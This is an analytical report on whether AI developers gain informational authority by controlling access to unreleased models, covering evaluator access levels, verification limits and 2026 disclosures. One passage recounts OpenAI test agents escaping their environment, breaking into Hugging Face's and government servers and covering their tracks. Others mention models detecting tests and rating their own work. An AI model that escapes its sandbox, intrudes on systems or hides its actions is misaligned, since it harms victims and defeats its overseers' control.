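# Developers' control over unreleased AI models as a source of authority

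## What informational authority is, and how control could produce it

A developer here means a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. For a time, each developer knows things about its newest model that nobody else can find out without its permission. During that time, governments still have to make policy, and reporters write about models they have never used. This arrangement might give developers a kind of authority. Ministers, regulators and the public might accept a developer's account of its own model because the developer controls the model, and even the best outside expert might be unable to win the same acceptance.

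### From training to release

To make a model, a developer passes a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The weights sit on servers that the developer owns or rents. Before any customer sees the model, staff test it and may start using it for their own work, such as writing code. Using a model inside the company is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever sells it.

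A model is released when anyone who accepts the ordinary terms can use it. Before then, a developer may give access to a few organisations, but this does not count as release because the developer chooses them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

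Outsiders can learn about a new model in a few ways. The developer publishes a system card, usually at release, which reports on the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and risks. Testing institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, may examine it earlier under voluntary agreements. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026. Independent evaluators, such as METR, are non-government organisations that assess models they did not build. To examine a model early, both institutes and evaluators need pre-release access, meaning permission to examine or use it before release. This access can be limited, such as an afternoon with a chat window, or extensive, such as a month with the developer's internal test records.

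### Authority, and what resembles it

A party has informational authority with an audience on a question when its standing leads the audience to treat its account as a reason to believe and act without checking it themselves.

Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model can find flaws in hospital software, and a health ministry orders hospitals to update their systems early. If the ministry acted because this developer made the report, and would respond the same way to the developer's next report of this kind, then the developer has informational authority with that ministry on that question. It may have none with another ministry, or with the same ministry on a different question, such as how many jobs the model will replace.

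The core of the definition comes from political scientists who study how bodies without armies or legislatures get states to follow them. Krisch (2017), in *Liquid authority in global governance*, contrasts an older view of authority as issuing binding commands with a "deference model", in which people follow someone because they recognise them as someone to follow. Krisch draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt to distinguish deference from both force and persuasion by argument. If a developer hands over its test records and a ministry's engineers read them and come to agree, the ministry has been persuaded and has not deferred. Krisch also distinguishes authority over people's conduct from authority over their beliefs. Informational authority works through belief, and conduct follows from it.

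Having an information advantage just means knowing more than others do. A developer that has told nobody about its new model has a large information advantage but no informational authority yet, because it has given no account for anyone to accept. Informational authority can also exist without an information advantage, since an audience may defer to somebody who knows no more than it does if it wrongly believes that person knows more.

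Power here means getting someone to comply by making it worse for them to refuse, and it can work even when they don't believe the claims behind the demand. According to Fried, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to two newly launched models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, but it argued that the government's findings did not justify the withdrawal. Because Anthropic complied without accepting the government's account of the models, the government had power over Anthropic but no informational authority with it on this question.

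Expert authority is harder to separate out, because it is one form of informational authority. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, define it as the recognition of experts' competence to make assessments and recommendations from what they know. Most people who take a structural engineer's word about a bridge could not repeat her calculations, but her standing rests partly on the fact that another engineer could, without her permission. This can be called earned expert authority. Developers of AI models are usually excellent engineers too, but some of their standing may come from the fact that their rivals cannot examine the unreleased models.

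### Can a company have authority at all?

The traditional view in international relations is that only states have authority, because only states have a recognised right to be obeyed. Hall and Biersteker argued that this was no longer true in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, the opening chapter of a 2002 volume. They pointed to firms that set international standards, campaigning organisations, religious movements, mafias and mercenary armies, and sorted these into market, moral and "illicit" authority. They distinguished authority from mere power by its legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to it consent without coercion. They also held that this recognition must be public and cover a definable domain.

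Hall and Biersteker trace consent to "persuasion, trust, or apathy", while Arendt excludes persuasion from authority. These views can be compatible, because a ministry can be persuaded by argument that a developer is reliable and then take the developer's word on particular models without argument. Apathy is harder to fit with informational authority, which requires that the developer's account affect what the audience believes and does. An official who files a system card unread has not checked it, but has not accepted it as a reason for anything either.

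Eight years later, three political scientists, Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell, defined authority more briefly as "the ability to induce deference in others" (quoted in Krisch). Desentis (2019), in *Who governs the globe?*, a Spanish summary of their opening chapter, lists the five sources they thought authority could have. Institutional authority comes from holding an office, and delegated authority comes from a higher body that lends some of its own. Expert authority rests on specialised knowledge, principled authority on values that others share, and capacity-based authority on a perceived ability to get things done.

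That list does not include control over who may examine the evidence. If such control produces deference, it is either a sixth source or, more plausibly, something that makes one of the five appear stronger than it is. In that case, the developer looks like the leading expert on its model partly because it has kept other experts away.

The German sociologist Max Weber noticed something similar in government offices a century ago. *Official Secrets* (Healy, 2006) quotes his description of bureaucratic administration as "domination through knowledge", in which technical knowledge is enough by itself to give extraordinary power. Weber also wrote, in a passage reproduced by Harper's in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), that every bureaucracy tries to improve its position by "keeping its knowledge and intentions secret", well beyond what its work requires, and that it naturally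 prefers a parliament too ill-informed to have any power. These passages are a precedent for only half of the idea, because they explain how secrecy shields officials from criticism but do not claim that it makes parliament believe them.

*The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by the political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, applies the theory of private authority to AI companies. It distinguishes epistemic, market and moral authority, and credits the companies with the first two. Epistemic authority here means a position as a trustworthy judge of what counts as knowledge and acceptable evidence about AI. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind function partly as research institutes, and their papers inform regulation. Erman and Furendal reserve moral authority for bodies such as AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that exists to promote aims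 widely regarded as good. They wrote while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and they worried about democracy, because nobody had authorised these companies to decide on anyone's behalf. They did not ask whether a company's standing comes from publishing good research or from withholding the means to check it, and their account would count both as epistemic authority.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) distinguishes epistemic authority from "institutional advantage". Epistemic authority needs grounds that justify deference and must remain open to correction. An institution has institutional advantage when its position stands in for those grounds and people fail to notice the substitution. The paper objects to the way companies and regulators treat people who form attachments to chatbots as confused, but the distinction also applies to unreleased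 models. One of the advantages it lists is the capacity to shape the evidence by which others judge the institution's claims, and a developer that decides who may test its model has that capacity very directly.

Unlike "institutional advantage", "informational authority" is a description rather than a criticism, and a developer could hold such authority and fully deserve it. The distinction may still matter for how long that authority would last. *Who governs the globe?* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2011), an interview about the book by Avant and her co-editors, argues that those who govern depend on continued deference, and so must convince people that they are acting consistently with the basis of their authority. If governments deferred to a developer as an expert, its authority would be at risk if they came to think they were really deferring to its control over access to unreleased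 models.

One objection is that none of this is authority. Darrington (2007), in the encyclopedia entry *Authority*, grants that private bodies with expertise may give others convincing reasons to follow them, but insists that being convinced differs from being obliged to obey. He is right about obligation, but the definition above does not include it. A ministry that takes a developer's word owes the developer nothing. His objection is still a reason to ask, each time a government acts on what a developer has told it, whether the government deferred to the developer or simply found the evidence convincing.

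### The argument

The case for thinking that control produces informational authority has four premises.

1. Before release, some facts about a model can be learned only inside the developer or with its permission.
2. The developer decides who gets permission, how deep it goes and what may be published.
3. The developer chooses which of its own findings to publish, and when.
4. Governments and the public must act before they can check, and they treat the developer's account as a reason to act.

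Therefore developers hold informational authority, and it rests on control, so equally able outsiders cannot match it.

The conclusion claims that developers hold informational authority and that their control over unreleased models produces it. The premises do not support these two claims equally. The first follows almost immediately from premise 4, provided that the audience accepts the developers' account because of their standing. If governments accept that account without checking it and act on it, they are already deferring. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to explain why they defer, and the distinctive part of the argument depends on whether that explanation is correct.

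Premise 1 is nearly trivial, since a single unimportant fact known only inside one company would make it true. The argument works only if the facts matter to policy and outsiders have no decent substitute for them. It also weakens once anyone can use the model, because outsiders can then check many of the developer's claims about what it can do, and authority that came only from exclusive access should fade. Outsiders never get this chance with models that a company uses internally and never releases.

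Events in the summer of 2026 made Premise 2 harder to assert. Fried writes that the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models weeks after its June order, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and to a framework giving the government access to future models before their public release. The administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a restricted group of approved partners while federal agencies ran security evaluations. The premise may hold for a university laboratory or a small country but fail for the US government, which can extract this kind of access. In that case, developers' informational authority would be weakest with the audience that matters most.

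Premise 4 combines a claim about time with a claim about trust. A government that has to act before it can check the developer's claims may still not believe them. It might assume the worst, ask a rival company, or do nothing. A shortage of time therefore does not show that the government will defer to the developer, which needs separate evidence.

The nearest systematic evidence concerns international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Liese and colleagues surveyed policy units in the national ministries of 121 countries, mostly through the heads of those units, and received 362 questionnaires, a response rate of 38 per cent. They asked how far each unit considered the advice of nine international bureaucracies because it regarded them as experts whose advice needed no further examination, which is very close to informational authority. The researchers expected poorly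 resourced ministries to defer more, since a ministry without its own experts struggles to check outside advice, but they found only "some indications" of this. Perceived success in dealing with global problems mattered most, and perceived impartiality made no difference.

If developers are like the IMF, a gap in knowledge is a rather weak source of deference, and an obvious commercial interest is less of a handicap than one might think. But the two cases involve different kinds of knowledge gap, and the argument depends on that gap. Liese and colleagues used national income as a proxy for it, so they measured whether a ministry could afford to check the IMF's work. A rich finance ministry can hire economists to redo that work, but any engineers it hired to check an unreleased model would still need someone to give them access. Nobody in the survey faced a gap of that kind.

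Even if governments do defer to developers, control may not be the reason. The people who built a model are usually among those most competent to assess it, so a government that defers to them might be responding to their competence or to their control over the model. If it is responding to a record of good research, then an outside group with an equally good record could in principle earn the same standing, and the second half of the conclusion is false. Telling these explanations apart requires a situation in which competence stays fixed and access changes.

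### Three invented cases

Suppose two teams of evaluators, Red and Blue, are known to be equally skilled. A developer lets Red examine its unreleased model but refuses Blue. A ministry wants to know whether the model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and it believes Red's answer. A month later, the developer has retrained the model. It withdraws Red's access and lets Blue in. Which team does the ministry now believe about the new version?

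If the ministry turns to Blue, it is deferring to Blue because of its access, since nothing else about the teams has changed. That is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to trust a witness who was in the room over an equally observant one who was not. If the ministry still prefers Red, it is deferring to Red because of its reputation, and the claim that control produces authority fails for this ministry.

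The swap also shows that having access is different from controlling it. Red had access but could not keep it. The developer gives Red and Blue whatever standing they have on this question, and can take it away. The ministry might distrust the developer completely and listen only to evaluators. The developer would then have no informational authority with the ministry, but would still decide which team could have any. That influence is real, and perhaps more important, but it doesn't establish the conclusion of the numbered argument, which depends on people accepting the developer's own account.

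An anonymous leaker might post a complete set of a developer's internal test results. On the questions those results cover, the leaker would know as much as the company and far more than any government, but nobody would take the leaker's word. Journalists would look for inconsistencies in the documents, engineers would try to reproduce the results, and everyone would ask the developer whether the documents were real.

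The leaker has an information advantage but no informational authority. If the documents are convincing, people will believe their contents because they checked them, which is persuasion. The telephone calls are more revealing, because even after losing its secret, the developer can still confirm or deny the documents more easily than anyone else. Its standing therefore depends on more than having facts that others lack. The leak may well destroy that standing if it shows that the developer's earlier statements were false, but it will not transfer it to the leaker.

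In the last case, a developer announces that its new model is too dangerous to release. Officials dismiss the warning, reasoning that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and that investors like powerful products. The developer controls the model and every test anyone has run on it, and it alone decides what to publish. Premises 1 to 3 are all true, but the developer has no informational authority with these officials. Control is therefore not sufficient, because the audience must also believe the developer. A second government might take the same announcement at face value and call an emergency meeting.

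Suppose the warning is true. The developer wants officials to believe it, but its secrecy gives them reason to doubt it, because nobody can check the claim and a company might say the same thing as marketing. The developer could repeat the warning more forcefully, or it could let an outsider examine the model. An examination might persuade the officials, but the developer would have to give up some of the control that was supposed to produce its authority.

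## What outsiders can and cannot learn without permission

The officials who dismissed that warning had no way to check it. Premise 1 generalises from their case to the claim that, before a model's release, outsiders cannot learn some facts about it without the developer's permission. How much the premise can support depends on what those facts are and on what outsiders can find out by other means.

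### What only the developer has

Before releasing a model, a developer holds the model itself, its training data, internal test results, logs of what employees have used it for, and records of what went wrong. The developer may also be the only party that knows the model exists. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 the company published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture in geometry, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. For most readers, an announcement like that is the first sign that a new model exists.

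The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, lists information asymmetries among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations, but they keep much of this private. They have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The report cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so an official worried about such threats could learn something useful from a description of the data alone.

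Developers don't know everything about their own models either. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular output, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go undetected before release. Premise 1 doesn't cover these unknowns, because it concerns facts that somebody has. The developer is better informed than anyone else about what a new model will do when millions of people use it, but may still be wrong.

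*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) gives a more detailed inventory, based on lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. It lists seven things that companies tend to have and their challengers tend to lack. The first two columns below summarise the list, and the third applies it to a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

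| What the company has | What this covers | Can an outsider get it before release without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, or the ability to send the model questions | No |
| Data | Training data, human feedback, test questions | No, apart from public test questions |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions | Only what the developer publishes |
| Logs | Traces of how people use the system | No |
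| Expertise | People who know how to test such systems | Yes, by hiring them |
| Compute | Processors to run the tests on | Yes, by renting them |
| Infrastructure | Software tools that make testing practical | Partly, by building them |

A rich government can buy the expertise, compute and much of the infrastructure it lacks without asking a developer for anything. But only the developer can supply the model, data, documentation and logs, which are the subject of Premise 1.

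Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot see a model's weights may learn as much by querying it, given enough compute and some user logs. This helps judges, who deal mostly with systems already in use. It helps much less before release, when querying the model also requires permission. An outsider could in principle train a similar model, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A large government could pay that, but it would then have a different model, because, as Cen and colleagues point out, nearly identical procedures can produce different systems.

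Reading a description of the method is not enough either. TrueAllele and FST are programs that calculate probabilities from DNA evidence for criminal trials. After a court ordered FST's source code opened, an audit found that the program ignored certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. This choice was not visible in the documentation, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. TrueAllele uses the same general method, yet judges have declined to compel disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties fought over it. In 2015, a California court reasoned that published validation studies were good enough. In 2021, a New Jersey court granted access after noticing that TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven studies in front of it.

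Cen and colleagues call the general pattern the "privatization of proof". The company can demand that a challenger justify any request for evidence, while it holds the evidence the challenger would need to justify it. Officials could face the same problem with an unreleased model. To argue that they should be allowed to examine it more closely, they would want test results that they can't get until somebody allows that examination.

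### Models that stay inside

Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers publish experiments on it and rivals analyze it. None of this happens when the only users are employees. The model's work goes into private code and the training of other models, and if it misbehaves, the people best placed to notice work for the company. Unreleased models may also be the ones that matter most, since Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

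*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information that developers should disclose about models they use for sensitive work such as AI research. The first is capabilities, including how far the internal model is ahead of the public ones. The second is usage, which covers the jobs the model does and how long it works without human direction. The third is safety mitigations, which covers how the developer monitors the model and whether anyone has tried to get the model to evade that monitoring. The fourth is governance, which covers who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

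One of their questions is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It is hard to think of any way to tell from outside. Two companies could ship equally good products on the same day even if one reviewed every change and the other reviewed none. The difference might show up only much later, if a model turned out to have been tampering with its successors' training data.

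Developers have reasons to keep details of their internal models secret. Disclosing the share of computing power that goes to these models could alert a rival to a new product well before release, and describing safeguards could help someone get round them. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers could publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties. Some laws already require reports on internal use. But a report is not much help if nobody can verify it, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks without outsiders being able to tell. They think developers have little incentive to do this, because a misleading report leaves a written record. This seems optimistic, since the record would embarrass the company only if the truth came out some other way.

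### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's proofs

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If this is right, governments should care a great deal. A ministry planning for AI systems that build their own successors would want to know how quickly the share is growing and whether the growth is real.

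To check the figure, an outsider would need a list of the work Anthropic did each month, the definition of "leading", and enough of Anthropic's internal records to see how the raters applied that definition. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating Claude's contribution. This does not make the figure wrong, but outsiders cannot rule out that the models overrated Claude's contribution, or that they overrated it more in August than in February. The first error would inflate the share, and the second would make it appear to grow even if it had not.

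Anthropic's other figures don't establish how much AI accelerates AI research. Claude writes about 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic disclosure that its staff became four times as productive on average when using Mythos Preview. Then in August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These reports could all be true. Writing code is one stage of research, and The Next Web reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck, so faster coding need not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. But outsiders have no independent figure to help them judge whether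 AI makes the research four times as fast or less than twice as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The nearest public sign is on GitHub, where programmers share code. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week, or 4.5 per cent of the total. That is a decent measure of how many customers use a released product, but it doesn't show who leads research at Anthropic.

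OpenAI's mathematics is a very different case because anyone with the right training could read the proofs, even though outsiders could not use the model. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). For about 42 per cent of the main results, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

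Checking began at once, and within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in one, on which the other two depended. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Outsiders could judge the papers without asking OpenAI for anything. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than some, while Roland Bauerschmidt in New York called some of the texts AI slop.

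Lean can confirm that a formal argument proves a formal statement, but someone still has to compare both with the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge did this for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In late October, OpenAI said its model had shown that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, rests on firm mathematical ground. Others cannot yet check the 1,147-page proof, because OpenAI left it with a committee of five physicists who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

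The 722 manuscripts are a much less reliable guide to how good the model is. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model's true success rate could be well above or well below the 9 per cent or so obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000, because the 372 are groups of related results, OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it found dull, and some of the published proofs may yet fail. Outsiders also don't know how hard the 4,000 problems were. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had set them itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this, Infobae reports.

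Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. He also objects to the claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, which he would treat as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute used for such results. OpenAI disclosed the average compute per result, equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, but no prompts and no compute figures for individual problems. Engadget described the breakthroughs as confirmed by the advisory group, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

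The two cases suggest that outsiders can verify a model's outputs without access to the model, but mostly cannot verify its rates, failures or limits. The reason is as much logic as secrecy. A developer that claims its model has proved a theorem can hand over the proof, which is all that outsiders need to check the claim. A claim that the model fails one time in ten covers all its attempts, including unpublished ones. A claim that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid covers attempts that nobody has made yet. To check either of these last two claims, somebody has to run the model or see a fair sample of its runs.

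A fair sample may also have to be large. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000. If the developer publishes 50 runs chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 50 will be harmless. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 random runs with no dangerous behaviour, and would need to know that the developer had not hand-picked them.

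A developer can often prove that its model is dangerous more easily than it can prove that the model is safe. If the danger was that the model could break into software, the developer whose warning the officials dismissed could have sent the makers of a widely used program a working attack on their product. That would have been easier than letting an outsider examine the model. The developer could do nothing comparable to prove a claim of safety, which outsiders must take on trust or check with the developer's permission.

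Outsiders can learn somewhat more about an unreleased model when they choose the questions. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because the list was fixed in advance, readers could count the failures. They could not do this with the ten proofs that OpenAI published around the start of August from a pre-release version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI said that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found no report of how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. First Proof is a better design, though it still relied on OpenAI being willing to enter and show all ten attempts.

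### Ways around permission

The simplest way for outsiders to test a model without the developer's permission is to wait for its release. They can then choose their own questions and count the failures. For example, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four to five problems right in First Proof's second round. That result did not depend on what OpenAI chose to publish.

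Outsiders' wait for access to a model varies a lot, and they never get access if the company only ever uses the model internally. AFP reported that OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers on 3 September, about five weeks after it published the ten proofs. OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes solution on 8 September, and Infobae still described the model behind it as not public on 29 November, more than eleven weeks later.

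Even released models are not always fully accessible. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it offered a standard version and a stronger one called Grok 4 Heavy. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that Heavy was difficult to test because it had no API, the connection that lets researchers send a model questions automatically, and because it searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve. Developers also update and retire models. Cen and colleagues warn that this can prevent anyone from examining the version that caused a particular harm. It can also prevent anyone from examining the version a developer described in a particular claim.

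Outsiders can start sooner with open-weight models. Their makers publish the weights, so anybody with enough compute can run, modify and test the model for as long as they like. If the best open-weight model were nearly as capable as the best closed one, tests on the open-weight model would be a rough guide to the closed one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the closed model's lead at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

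A percentage is an odd way to express this gap, and it makes the gap sound tiny. The index takes its rankings from Arena, a leaderboard that asks people which of two answers they prefer and turns their votes into ratings similar to those used in chess. The top model had 1,503 points. If the 3.3 per cent refers to these points, the lead is about 48 points, and by the standard chess formula people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 times in 100. This is a modest difference in how much people like the answers. The difference in a specific ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could be much larger, and the lead in points does not convert into a number of months.

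The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, because Arena can rank only models that people can try. The gap between an open-weight model and whatever a leading developer is running internally is therefore larger than the rankings show, by an amount outsiders cannot measure. A ministry could test another company's open-weight model to learn whether models of roughly that strength can help an amateur attack a power grid. But even if that model exactly matched OpenAI's in ability, the test would not show whether OpenAI's monitoring works or what happened when OpenAI's staff tested their own model.

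Reports from people whom a model has harmed can arrive much faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage in *Fortune*, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) says that OpenAI revealed the incident, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI revealed whose agents they were.

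Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to describe what had happened to its own servers, and the public heard about the attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. This is a counterexample to a strong version of premise 1. But Hugging Face could describe only the break-in. Outside investigators needed OpenAI's records to find out how the agents had escaped and what they were after, and they needed OpenAI's permission to see them.

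Hugging Face had also noticed the attack, but other victims may not notice one, and would then have to learn of it from the developer. The cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI said around the start of October that it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its AI systems, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, though it added that a notice did not necessarily mean that a system had been compromised. Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and in September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long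 to inform the Government".

The remaining source is the developer's own employees, several of whom spoke out in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Others spoke while still employed. Mikita Balesni, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Outsiders learn from such statements what some well-informed people fear, but very little about how a particular model behaved in a particular test, which is the sort of fact premise 1 concerns.

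OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. It said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, reported that the investigation began after a September article about Astra said the model's design improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for humans to see. According to this account, OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had been messaging an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, on Signal, reportedly with disappearing messages. The company suspected them of passing him details of its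 model designs.

The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, but the *Journal* did not link the dismissals to it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The researchers said in their open letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

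OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and the BBC, in a report carried by KBC, agreed. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

The researchers might have been trying to make AI safer and still have broken a reasonable policy, and OpenAI might have enforced that policy more eagerly against its critics. An outsider would need to see what the researchers shared to judge, but OpenAI regards that material as confidential, and publishing it would repeat the alleged offence. The researchers say they fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, outsiders will hear less from inside OpenAI, whoever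 was right about the Signal messages.

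## Independent evaluators admitted by the developer

Employees know a great deal but risk their jobs by sharing it. Evaluators invited by the developer can study some of the same records with its permission. These invitations are a good way to test premise 2, that the developer decides who may examine a model, how deeply, and what they may publish. Non-government evaluators have no legal power to demand access, so they get only what the developer chooses to give them.

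The nonprofit METR is the best-known example. It lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, and it carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and have open weights, so METR could test them without anyone's permission.

### Model, information and time

Access can mean very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it.

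A developer can give an evaluator black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model.

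Testing a model can take far longer with black-box access than with grey-box access. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a particular dangerous instruction, an evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. An evaluator with grey-box access who can read the model's probabilities for that exact text can calculate the chance from a single query, though this works only for wording the evaluator has thought of in advance.

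The information a developer can give an evaluator includes the training data, the safeguards, the planned release settings and the developer's own test results. Without those results, an evaluator may spend its time repeating the developer's work instead of looking for dangers the developer missed.

Developers give outside evaluators anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days to test a model before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their overseers, and the UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testing software broke, and an evaluator with only a few days may have to report the failure without finding out which.

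Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three levels, AL1 to AL3. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It offers basic assurance and can reveal vulnerabilities, and they think this may be enough for a minor update. If an evaluator at AL1 sees a model do something dangerous, that shows the model is capable of it, but seeing nothing dangerous is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

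AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, so the evaluator can focus its tests where problems are likely. A clean result is then some evidence that the particular dangers tested for are absent. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk. They suggest it when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They also match the levels to three phrases in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and the shallowest level, oddly, corresponds to "best practice".

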